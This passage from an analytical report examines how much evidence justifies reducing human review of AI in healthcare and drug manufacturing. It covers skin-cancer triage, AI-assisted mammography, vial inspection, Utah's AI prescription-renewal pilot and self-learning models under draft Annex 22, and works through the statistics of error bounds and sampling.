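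The manufacturer's figures are better than the independent study's. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all employees of Skin Analytics, covers 150,854 patients. It reports that 99.5% of the lesions DERM called benign were not cancer, or one missed cancer in every 200 cleared lesions. The independent study found only four missed cancers, so chance could explain the difference between the two rates. But Skin Analytics had confirmed outcomes for only 77.5% of the lesions DERM assessed, and some of the rest may have been cancers.

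Missing outcomes also caused a dispute over DERM's earlier results. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the manufacturer's study at two NHS trusts, concluded that there was enough evidence to remove the second read for low-risk lesions. Second readers had overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, but the study recorded no cancers among 1,783 patients whom the newer version would have discharged.

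Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on that study, noticed that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell sharply after the software update, from 15.9% to 8.0% at one trust and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. Because a software update can't change how many patients have cancer, they suspected that many patients were still waiting for biopsies or results, so their cancers weren't yet in the data. The study team's *Response* accepted part of this criticism but said that it did not substantially undermine the results, and that DERM had continued to meet its targets in about 30,000 later cases.

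NICE's outside reviewers estimated that a second read could raise the share of cancers detected from 95% to around 98%. If 10,000 people are referred and 6% have cancer, which NICE says is typical of urgent referrals, DERM alone would miss 30 of the 600 cancers, and DERM with a second reader would miss 12. If DERM discharged 3,000 of them and each second read cost £17, the manufacturer's price, the service would pay £51,000 to find 18 more cancers, or about £2,800 each. It would also pay for appointments for the healthy people the second reader called in.

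Hospitals are now dropping the second read on a large scale. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local practice. In October 2026, Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* announced what the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. The benefit to patients isn't guaranteed, because *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) found no consistent improvement in waiting times across 24 trusts that had introduced AI triage.

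### One reader instead of two for mammograms

Unlike these studies, the Swedish MASAI trial followed the cleared patients for years to see who became ill. It also randomly assigned people to AI or standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women.

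In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers on the images.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the team had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the trial met its goal. But the confidence interval also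 includes no difference, so the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. It also required 44% fewer readings, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that screening programs can use a score to decide which mammograms need a second reader.

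A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, however low its score, so the trial isn't evidence for removing the last reader. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the AI's help in finding cancers. If the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low score, the only remaining check was a single radiologist using the same AI. In the Nottingham eye-tracking study, readers missed many more cancers when a tool had failed to mark them.

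### Vials and false rejects

Automated inspection of injectable medicines, which Stockton and colleagues place at stage 4, is the closest equivalent in manufacturing. Older machines use cameras and rules written by engineers, and they can mistake glare for a crack or a bubble for a particle. Amgen's Jorge Delgado says in Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025) that, by some estimates, these machines reject up to 20% of acceptable products, and sometimes more.

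Machine learning can reduce this waste. At a Thermo Fisher factory in Monza, Italy, combining AI with human expertise cut false rejects in particle inspection by 84%, according to The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI-Driven Inspection*. On a line that wrongly rejected 20% of its good vials, the same improvement would lower that rate to 3.2%.

Fewer false rejects don't make the medicine safer, though. A company can reduce them by setting the machine to accept more vials, including defective ones. Suppose a batch of 100,000 vials contains 100 with defects, and a new model cuts false rejects from 20,000 to 3,200 but misses three defective vials instead of one. The factory keeps 16,800 more good vials, but three times as many defective vials reach patients. To judge the change, a company needs both the false-reject rate and the missed-defect rate, measured on the same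 vials.

Published figures for missed defects are much harder to find. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) says that studies have found better defect detection and fewer false rejects, but its abstract gives no rates. The comparison is also with conventional machines, while the usual reference is human inspectors. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes manual inspection of every container as the standard, though too slow for high-volume production.

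Manufacturers often use the Knapp test to compare a machine with human inspectors. The inspectors examine a mixed set of good and defective containers many times. Any container they reject at least 70% of the time belongs to the "reject zone". The machine passes if it rejects the containers in that zone at least as reliably as the inspectors did.

For example, people might reject a vial with a glass splinter nine times out of ten and one with a faint fibre three times out of ten. The machine would have to match people on the vial with the splinter, but it could accept the one with the fibre every time and still pass. Like any test on a fixed set, this test also can't show how a trained model will handle a new kind of defect, such as particles from a worn stopper.

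### Does the control respond when the model is wrong?

Most of these results are averages. A system can score well because its controls stop many errors or because the model makes few, and the average doesn't show which. If the model later makes more errors, a company that has measured only the average won't know whether the controls will stop them.

To tell whether built-in controls catch errors, researchers need to know what the model would have answered for the cases the controls held back. IDx-DR gives no diagnosis for a photograph it rejects, so the German study can't show how many wrong answers the image check prevented. A developer could run the model on rejected images without releasing the answers. Error rates of 30% on rejected images and 3% on accepted ones would show that the check holds back images the model is much more likely to get wrong, while rates of 4% and 3% would suggest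 that it mostly creates extra work.

In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, the automatic controls that came before the diagnosis stopped none of the four cancers. The exclusion rules had admitted all four lesions, and DERM had accepted the photographs. Only the human reviewer prevented the discharges. At Moga, the image check missed 46 of 50 unreadable eyes. These are few cases from two services, but in both, the automatic checks passed most or all of the cases that should have gone to a person.

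Image checks are also designed to find poor photographs, so a sharp photograph of an unusual cancer would pass. The medical systems mostly lack an independent measurement like the one a scale provides on a filling line. The biopsy or examination that could show the AI was wrong usually happens only if somebody already suspects disease.

### Factories can look again

Manufacturers can test their controls more directly than hospitals can. Engineers can scratch a vial, add a particle of known size, and send the vial past the camera a hundred times under different lighting. After a software change, they can run the same vials again, and if they doubt a result, they can open the container. Manufacturers also keep samples of finished batches to re-examine if a problem appears later.

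Those samples, like the ones tested before release, are usually too few to include a rare defect. By the time someone finds one, hospitals may have used much of the batch, and a recall can recover only what is left.

Hospitals can run new software on stored images, but those images can't show whether a patient later developed cancer. To find out, someone has to follow the patient, who may move away or wait months for a biopsy. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. A service that relied only on such outcomes could use a faulty model for years before noticing. Unlike a factory, it can also ask patients to come back if a lesion changes, but this safeguard works only if they notice the change and return.

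Health services have published far more than drug manufacturers about what their systems miss, even though manufacturers can measure missed defects more easily. Manufacturers normally have to measure them when they validate an inspection machine, but the results mostly stay in company files. A regulator's inspector can ask to see those results, but another manufacturer deciding whether to remove its own human inspectors usually can't.

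## How much evidence justifies withdrawing human review?

ISPE's six-step path towards self-control lets a company move to the next step after "sufficient experience" but doesn't give a number. The US state of Utah has published one for an AI that renews prescriptions. Under an agreement, a physician had to approve the renewals of the first 250 patients before the AI could send prescriptions to pharmacies by itself.

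The AI belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time so that the state can see how an AI product performs. Its terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

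### Utah's three phases

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label, and answers the AI's questions about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system also looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The original list had 192 entries, including vitamins, ibuprofen, antidepressants, birth-control pills and blood thinners. It has no controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

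The table shows the phases as signed. The last column applies ISPE's definitions, since ISPE has not rated the programme.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When | ISPE stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | 2 |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards | 3 |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the AI handed over | Afterwards | 4 |

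In every phase, the AI must hand a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient may be having a complication from the drug, or there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results, so the number of patients was the only fixed threshold for leaving phase 1. The state later changed that threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

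Patients keep the right to sue. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and Doctronic must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own funds. In May, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

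Physicians' responsibility is less clear. The office says publicly that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But the state's licensing division promises in the signed agreement not to discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. If that promise still holds, a physician could have hundreds of renewals in their name and little personal reason to look at them. That would weaken one of the main arguments for having a named person.

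### The medical board's call to stop

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. Its members argued that each refill requires a clinical judgement about dose, side effects and new interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

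The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because practising clinicians had vetted the plan and a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials invited the board to examine the data with them, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

The state's answer covers phase 1, but the strongest objections concern what comes after it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians objected to any renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Reviewing only 5% of renewals would miss most of those chances, even if the AI followed its guidelines perfectly.

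Doctronic's founders argue that the larger danger is that patients stop taking their medicine because renewing it is too much trouble. They call their drug list very conservative and hope to expand it. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

Doctronic's founders consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical care, but the founders wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought its permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If so, Doctronic won't have to pass a federal review like IDx-DR's, which involved a trial of 900 people and a pass mark set in advance, and the state will decide how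 much evidence is enough.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make the result even less likely. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

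| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. At 10,000 renewals a month, that would be 120 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. A system that made a serious error in one of every 200 renewals would have a 29% chance of getting through 250 without any (0.995²⁵⁰).

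The calculation assumes that the company fixed the number of cases in advance. If the company could restart the count after every error until it had 250 cases in a row without one, even a poor system would eventually pass.

Whether 1.2% is good enough for phase 2 depends on how quickly someone can correct a mistake. Most of these patients already take the drug, so a physician who spots a doubtful renewal the next morning can usually phone the patient before any harm occurs. That call is less likely to come in time for someone on a blood thinner who has started to bleed. The agreement sets no deadline for the later review, although the state told the board it would happen "soon after" the AI issues the prescription.

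If physicians read every case in phase 2, as the agreement provides, and found no errors, the total would be 1,250 clean cases and the bound would fall to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases. The 1,000 patients would then add only about 100 reviewed cases, and the bound would be almost 0.9% if none had errors.

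### What a monthly sample can miss

In phase 3, physicians see only a fraction f of the renewals. If k errors occur, a random sample has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of containing at least one. With 5% sampling and 20 errors, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The other 36% of the time, the sample contains no errors, and the monthly report looks the same as it would for a system that made no errors.

Sampling 10% would reduce the chance of missing all 20 errors to 12%. Reviewers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error only after the service had made 59 errors under 5% sampling, or 29 under 10%.

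These figures hold only if the physician recognises every error in the sample. If the physician recognises only 60%, a 5% sample works like a 3% sample, and the chance of finding none of the 20 errors rises from 36% to 54%.

A company can improve its chance of catching dangerous errors, without adding reviews, by concentrating them on the drugs that can do the most harm. Suppose 500 of 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, and four of those are wrong. A 5% sample of all renewals takes 500 reviews and has a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. If physicians instead review half of the blood-thinner renewals and 250 of the others, that chance rises to 94%. However, they become less likely to catch errors with other drugs. If 20 of the other 9,500 renewals are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one falls from 64% to about 41%.

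Doctronic also plans to have a language model screen every patient conversation. That could find errors outside the sample, but someone would first have to measure how many errors the screening model catches, and it might miss the same problems the first model misses.

### When the count has to start again

A large sample can still include too few cases from one group to show how often errors occur in that group. If only ten of the first 250 patients took blood thinners and all ten renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05¹ᐟ¹⁰). The other 240 cases add little evidence about blood thinners, because handling allergy tablets well doesn't rule out failing to ask about bleeding.

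Utah's switch to counting each medication group separately is an improvement for this reason. The office doesn't define the groups in its public answers. If they match the nine classes in the original drug list, releasing every group from human review would take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250 patients. The blood thinner class includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug, so a company could still fill most of that quota with the easier aspirin prescriptions.

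The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come straight back to renew a second or third medicine. If a patient has failing kidneys and the AI misses this, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason. So 250 prescriptions from 100 patients provide less evidence than 250 prescriptions from 250 patients, but the formula treats them as equal.

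The state has added, or at least proposed, safeguards for some of the riskier drugs. Under the May memorandum, a request for apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would begin with questions about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The patient would also need recent laboratory results on file and a physician's visit at about 90 days. These controls may well prevent harm, but they are untested until cases have gone through them.

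Changes to the model create a similar problem, because the reviewed cases are evidence about the version that handled them, and Doctronic plans to keep improving its system. In the early results, physicians thought 31% of the AI's handovers were overcautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests.

Suppose the AI receives 1,000 renewal requests and refers 280 to physicians, who consider 87 of the referrals unnecessary. A retuned version might renew those 87 by itself, along with a few of the 193 that did need a physician. The old version approved none of these cases, so its clean record provides no evidence about them.

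A company wouldn't have to repeat all its testing every time it corrects a spelling mistake. It could run the new version on old cases and have physicians review every decision that changed. But this AI also chooses which questions to ask. If the new version asks a different question, the old transcript doesn't contain the patient's answer, so the company needs new patients to test that part.

### Agreement with physicians and safety

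Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one physician had accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

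The second review could only raise the figure, because the 91% of cases that the first physician had accepted never got a second opinion. If second physicians had read those too and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. The 97% figure therefore can't be compared with a requirement that two physicians approve.

An agreement rate can also understate how good a system is. Fierce Healthcare reports that in most cases sent to a second physician, the second physician disagreed with the first one's request for more information. If two competent physicians often differ over whether to ask for another blood test, even an excellent AI can't match both.

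The larger problem is that the AI and the physician can make the same mistake, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that another clinic had diagnosed kidney disease, the record would look fine to both. The office's memorandum lists what Surescripts doesn't reliably contain, including laboratory values, new diagnoses, and notes that another doctor has stopped a drug. The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their full health records, without making this a condition of renewal.

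Automation bias could also raise agreement if the physicians see the AI's recommendation before they form their own view. The state could separate these effects by giving independent physicians the complete health records without the AI's answer. Its office has started an outside review but has not published a result that would settle the question.

Patient outcomes would be better evidence than either kind of agreement, but they take longer to appear and are harder to collect. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed two months after a renewal may never tell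 the company, and the hospital may not know that an AI was involved.

In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, physician Yusuf Yesil (2026) similarly regards agreement as a measure of whether the system followed the protocol. Before the state removes oversight, he wants trials that follow patients forward in time. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal and compare hospital visits, missed doses and abnormal blood tests.

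### Authority earned by evidence

Doctronic was still in phase 1 after seven months. Its first agreement was due to end in October 2026, and in its public answers in late November, the office didn't say whether it had extended the agreement or let any medication group advance.

Utah has since approved more pilots. Three reported in October could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). A separate company, Legion Health, plans to start using AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients before the end of the year, according to a 2 December report (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let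 AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

The acne service, Nolla Health, is the first in Utah whose AI may start a treatment, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. The office has set stricter terms for it than it originally set for Doctronic:

- Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first.
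- To advance, the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription, for instance because the patient is pregnant or under 18.
- In the final stage, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month.
- A severe adverse event or critical system failure returns the service to full physician review.

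The rule about hard stops is better evidence of safety than the 95% agreement threshold, which would allow 12 disagreements in 250 cases, however serious. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many patients triggered a hard stop. If only 20 did and the system caught them all, it could still be missing up to 14% of such patients. The company could test the rules far more often with simulated patients, though a rule can work only if the AI records the patient's answers correctly.

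The idea behind these terms also appears in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), which argues that a clinical AI should earn authority through accumulated evidence, stable behaviour and the results of real reviews. At the paper's first level, the AI only watches for discrepancies and raises alerts. At the second, it proposes changes that people can review. At the third, it may take limited actions in clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

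Zabolotnii and colleagues compare clinical AI to a measuring instrument, which nobody should use on patients before calibrating it and establishing how uncertain its readings are. By that standard, a company that reports "no errors in 250 cases" should add that the true error rate could be 1.2%. But Zabolotnii and colleagues don't set an error rate or number of cases for moving between levels, so a regulator who adopted their scheme would have to choose both.

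### The performance of the process being replaced

One way to choose is to apply clause 4.3 of the draft Annex 22, which requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The draft covers only medicine factories, but a clinic could make the same comparison.

If an AI makes no serious mistakes in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its serious error rate is about 3/n. So if physicians made a serious mistake in one of every 200 renewals, a company would need about 600 cases without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that its AI was no worse. If physicians made one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Utah's 250 cases would be enough only if physicians made serious mistakes in at least 1.2% of renewals.

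A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. An AI as good as the physicians in the first example would complete 600 cases without an error only 5% of the time. One with a fifth of their error rate would still fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). A company that doesn't want to reject good systems therefore needs a larger test that permits a few errors.

The state doesn't know how often physicians get renewals wrong. Its memorandum describes clinics where a covering physician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, but acknowledges that national data on the depth of those reviews are limited. It also notes that Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. A system that asks every patient about side effects might do well compared with such a process, but might not compared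 with a physician who knows the patient and has this month's blood tests.

Without the AI, some patients would not get their prescriptions renewed at all. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. If the AI kept enough people on their treatment, it could do more good than harm even with a somewhat higher error rate than a physician's. That argument depends on how many patients would otherwise have gone without a renewal, and three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefit.

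None of the benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement measures how often ordinary clinics are wrong. Independent physicians could compare the AI with the clinics by judging a mix of prescription renewals from both, without knowing which came from the AI.

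## Can a system that corrects itself stay validated?

At ISPE's stage 5, an AI subsystem carries out a step, controls itself and corrects itself, and nobody routinely checks its outputs. Whether a company can keep such a system validated depends on whether the system fixes individual answers, adjusts the process it runs, or changes the model that produces the answers. If it changes the model, the company is no longer using the version it tested.

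In 2022, Erdmann and colleagues described ISPE's stage 5 system as one that changes the weighting of its variables or acquires new data until its output reaches a defined certainty. This wording groups systems that alter their own model with systems that only acquire new data, which they can do without changing the model.

According to *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* by Müller, Keine and colleagues (2026), the 2025 guide rates automatic updating separately from autonomy, on a scale called adaptiveness. So a system can retrain itself every night and still be at autonomy stage 2 if a person approves each output.

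### Correcting an output, a process or a model

| What the system corrects | Example | What stays fixed | Whether the original tests still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output | A camera photographs a vial again because the first picture was blurred | The model and the rule for taking another picture | Yes, if they covered repeat pictures |
| A process | Software raises a dryer's temperature because the powder is too wet | The model and the approved temperature range | Yes, inside that range |
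| The model | Software retrains an inspection model on last month's vials | At most, the retraining procedure | Only to the old version |

Correcting an output is the easiest kind of self-correction to validate, but the company has to fix the rule for repeating a measurement in advance and test the whole sequence, including the repeats. Suppose a crack shows in 90% of pictures of a vial, and the system takes up to five pictures and accepts the vial as soon as one looks clean. This is like an analyst repeating a failing test until it passes. The system would accept the cracked vial 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if it took a single picture.

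For years, factories have used advanced process control to adjust their processes. The consultancy EY considers this acceptable under GMP because companies define and govern the models, limits and changes. EY also notes that conventional process control is deterministic, while AI agents are probabilistic and adaptive.

Automated insulin delivery works similarly. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm raises or lowers the pump's insulin rate without a doctor approving each change. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm will give too much insulin even if it works perfectly, so the developer has to test the sensor, algorithm and pump together.

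Some of these systems also update their estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs, which is a small change to the model. The developer can still test this thoroughly, because a fixed rule changes only a few numbers and the developer can simulate patients across the whole plausible range. Nobody can test every way retraining might change a neural network with millions of parameters.

### Why a changing model strains validation

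Drapeau explains that validation depends on the system in use staying close enough to the one the company tested. Change control is meant to show when it no longer is. A model that updates itself can become too different from the tested version without anyone deciding to change it.

A company could test every new version, but this can take more work than reviewing every output. A test of 3,000 new cases is enough to rule out a serious error rate above one in 1,000, provided the model makes no serious errors on them. If the model updates weekly and each version gets such a test, people have to establish the right answers for 156,000 cases a year. A system that processes 10,000 reports a month produces only 120,000 outputs in that time.

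Müller and colleagues list four possible triggers for an update: a set time has passed, a set amount of data has arrived, a performance measure has crossed a limit, or a single new data point has come in. If the model updates with every data point, no version lasts long enough for anyone to test it. They recommend saving interim versions of such models, but acknowledge that a company may be able to rebuild past versions only partially and that some designs may make it impossible to trace fully how the model behaved at a given time. If a hospital later reported a faulty syringe, the manufacturer might be unable to rerun the model that chose the machine's settings when the syringe was made, which would be a data-integrity problem even if the model had been right.

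The system may also learn from its reviewers' mistakes. Müller and colleagues suggest that tools for describing deviations or recommending corrective actions could learn directly from operators' feedback. But the quality team had approved every rating from the deviation tool described in Pharmaceutical Online, for example, so a version that learned from those approvals would have treated the packaging site's low ratings as correct.

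If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, 4% of the approved answers are still wrong. Retraining treats all the approved answers as correct. A dashboard that measures the model against the same answers shows an error rate of 6% instead of 10%.

Updates affect the reviewers' qualifications too. Drapeau argues that a reviewer is qualified to use one version of one system for one task, rather than "AI qualified" in general, and that the company has to reassess the qualification when any of these changes. He compares this qualification to the simulations in which operators fill vials with a nutrient medium instead of medicine, which test the operators and the equipment together. By his standard, a company whose model changes every week would have to reassess its reviewers' qualifications every week.

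### What ISPE's 2025 guide adds

In 2022, ISPE's working group had no validation concept for self-learning systems, though it expected strategies for controlling them in the near future. The 2025 guide now recommends controls for both the model and the way it learns. Müller and colleagues, who include Erdmann, list four:

- robust management of the data;
- tests of the learning behaviour itself;
- well-designed human oversight;
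- clear triggers for stopping the learning.

Testing the learning behaviour is the most important addition, because the updating procedure stays the same when the model changes, so a company can validate it. Engineers could feed a copy of the system a year of recorded data, adding readings from a failing sensor, a batch of wrong labels and data on a new supplier's material. They would then check whether the model adapted to the new material and stopped learning from the bad data. If it passed, they would have evidence about the updating procedure, but only for the kinds of trouble they had thought of.

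Müller and colleagues also describe a "controlled space", a set of numerical limits within which the model may evolve. If the model leaves that space, the system switches to a stable model that doesn't learn, or to fixed rules, while people investigate. The company also reviews how the model has changed over many versions, because small changes can add up to a large one.

The case study is a line that makes plastic syringes around the clock. The machine wears as it ages, so it behaves differently in month 60 than in month 1, and the raw material varies between batches and suppliers. The AI subsystem reads hundreds of measurements from the machine and proposes new settings. Settings within ranges the company has already validated go either to a person for approval or straight to the machine.

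The team planned the introduction in four steps:

1. The tool runs beside the process. Experts can see its recommendations but still make the adjustments themselves.
2. An experienced person accepts or rejects each recommendation. Charts show how the model changed between versions, for instance if a measurement that used to matter no longer does.
3. The system updates its model automatically. It considers a new version for live use only if the process is within specification and the version's quality measures have improved.
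4. Retraining becomes fully closed-loop. The team left this step for later work.

Experts could see the tool's advice at the first step, although the company had not fully validated the tool. Erdmann and colleagues warned that in this situation people may begin to rely on a system that officially does nothing.

Output rose by 5%, and its variation across shifts fell by 30%. Müller and colleagues conclude that learning models can help reduce disturbances in production. But their baseline is the line before it had any optimisation tool, so a static model that engineers retrained every few months might have done as well. They also say the approach reduces scrap but give no figure.

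They consider the effect on product quality indirect because the line still inspects every syringe. Inspection is a strong safeguard against the defects it can detect, but new moulding settings might also make the plastic more brittle, which a camera could miss. The claim that the AI has no direct effect on quality therefore depends on which defects the inspection can detect.

### Why draft Annex 22 excludes these models

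The draft bars dynamic models, which keep learning during use, from critical work. It also bars probabilistic and generative models from such work. The reasons are unstated but fairly clear from the rest of the text.

Dynamic models are difficult to keep validated because the manufacturer has to assess every change to a model and decide whether to retest it. PIC/S also requires the final test to use data, and usually physical objects, that played no part in training. A model that learns from whatever passes its camera could learn from the test vials. According to Müller and colleagues, the main concern holding back dynamic systems is that a model might update without human verification and affect product quality or patients.

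Probabilistic models raise a different problem, because a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. If a model misjudges a particular deviation in one run out of 20, a single test run will usually miss the fault. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence would take 59 correct runs of that case. But a computer can easily repeat the runs, and a person has to establish the right answer only once. Randomness alone therefore seems a weak reason to ban these models from tasks with a clear right answer, such as assigning a risk class.

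Drapeau makes a similar point. Drug companies already validate tests on living cells, whose results vary, and they rely on people, who vary even more. He finds other features of large language models harder to deal with:

- A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A good score might partly measure memory.
- When someone asks the model to explain an answer, it produces more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
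- The supplier may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without the manufacturer noticing.

Because of the last problem, a model can be documented as static and still change in use. A company could avoid this by running its own frozen copy, but it still would not know what was in the training data.

The draft allows a static inspection model to accept vials that nobody looks at, but it bars a model that retrains itself from critical decisions, even if the model only advises and a person approves the decision. These rules are consistent if the drafters doubt that a reviewer would notice when an update had made the advice worse.

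### Industry's objections and EMA's second look

Paris reported that many companies and associations told EMA the guidance shouldn't ban specific technologies outright. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the model is for, and what controls and oversight apply.

Müller and colleagues add that excluding dynamic models can itself create risk, because a static model gradually stops matching a process that changes. The syringe line illustrates this risk, but under the draft, engineers can still retrain an outdated model, test the new version and release it under change control. The case for dynamic models is strongest where conditions change faster than people can do that work.

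The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Müller and colleagues call a system static if each new version goes into use only after the usual human verification. Software could therefore collect the data and retrain the model every month, and the system would probably satisfy the draft as long as a person verified each version and its parameters stayed frozen until the next. A change in the rule would let the companies put new versions into use without that human verification.

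For its summer workshop on whether to base the rule on risk instead, EMA asked experts what validation should mean for adaptive models and how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether guardrails might sometimes take so much effort that a company shouldn't use generative AI for certain critical tasks.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave all six topics on the open first day, 30 June, to speakers from industry bodies. Three went to the drug companies' federation EFPIA, two to the Parenteral Drug Association and one to ISPE. Martin Heitmann, a co-author of the syringe article, had the longest slot, on validation and life-cycle management. EMA had also invited academics and regulators, but the agenda lists no academic presentation.

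The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on 1 July. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report. In mid-August, Drapeau still described it as expected. He sees the workshop as a sign that EMA may drop the exclusion, though he says this is his own inference. Until EMA publishes its conclusions, a manufacturer can't know which guardrails would be enough.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

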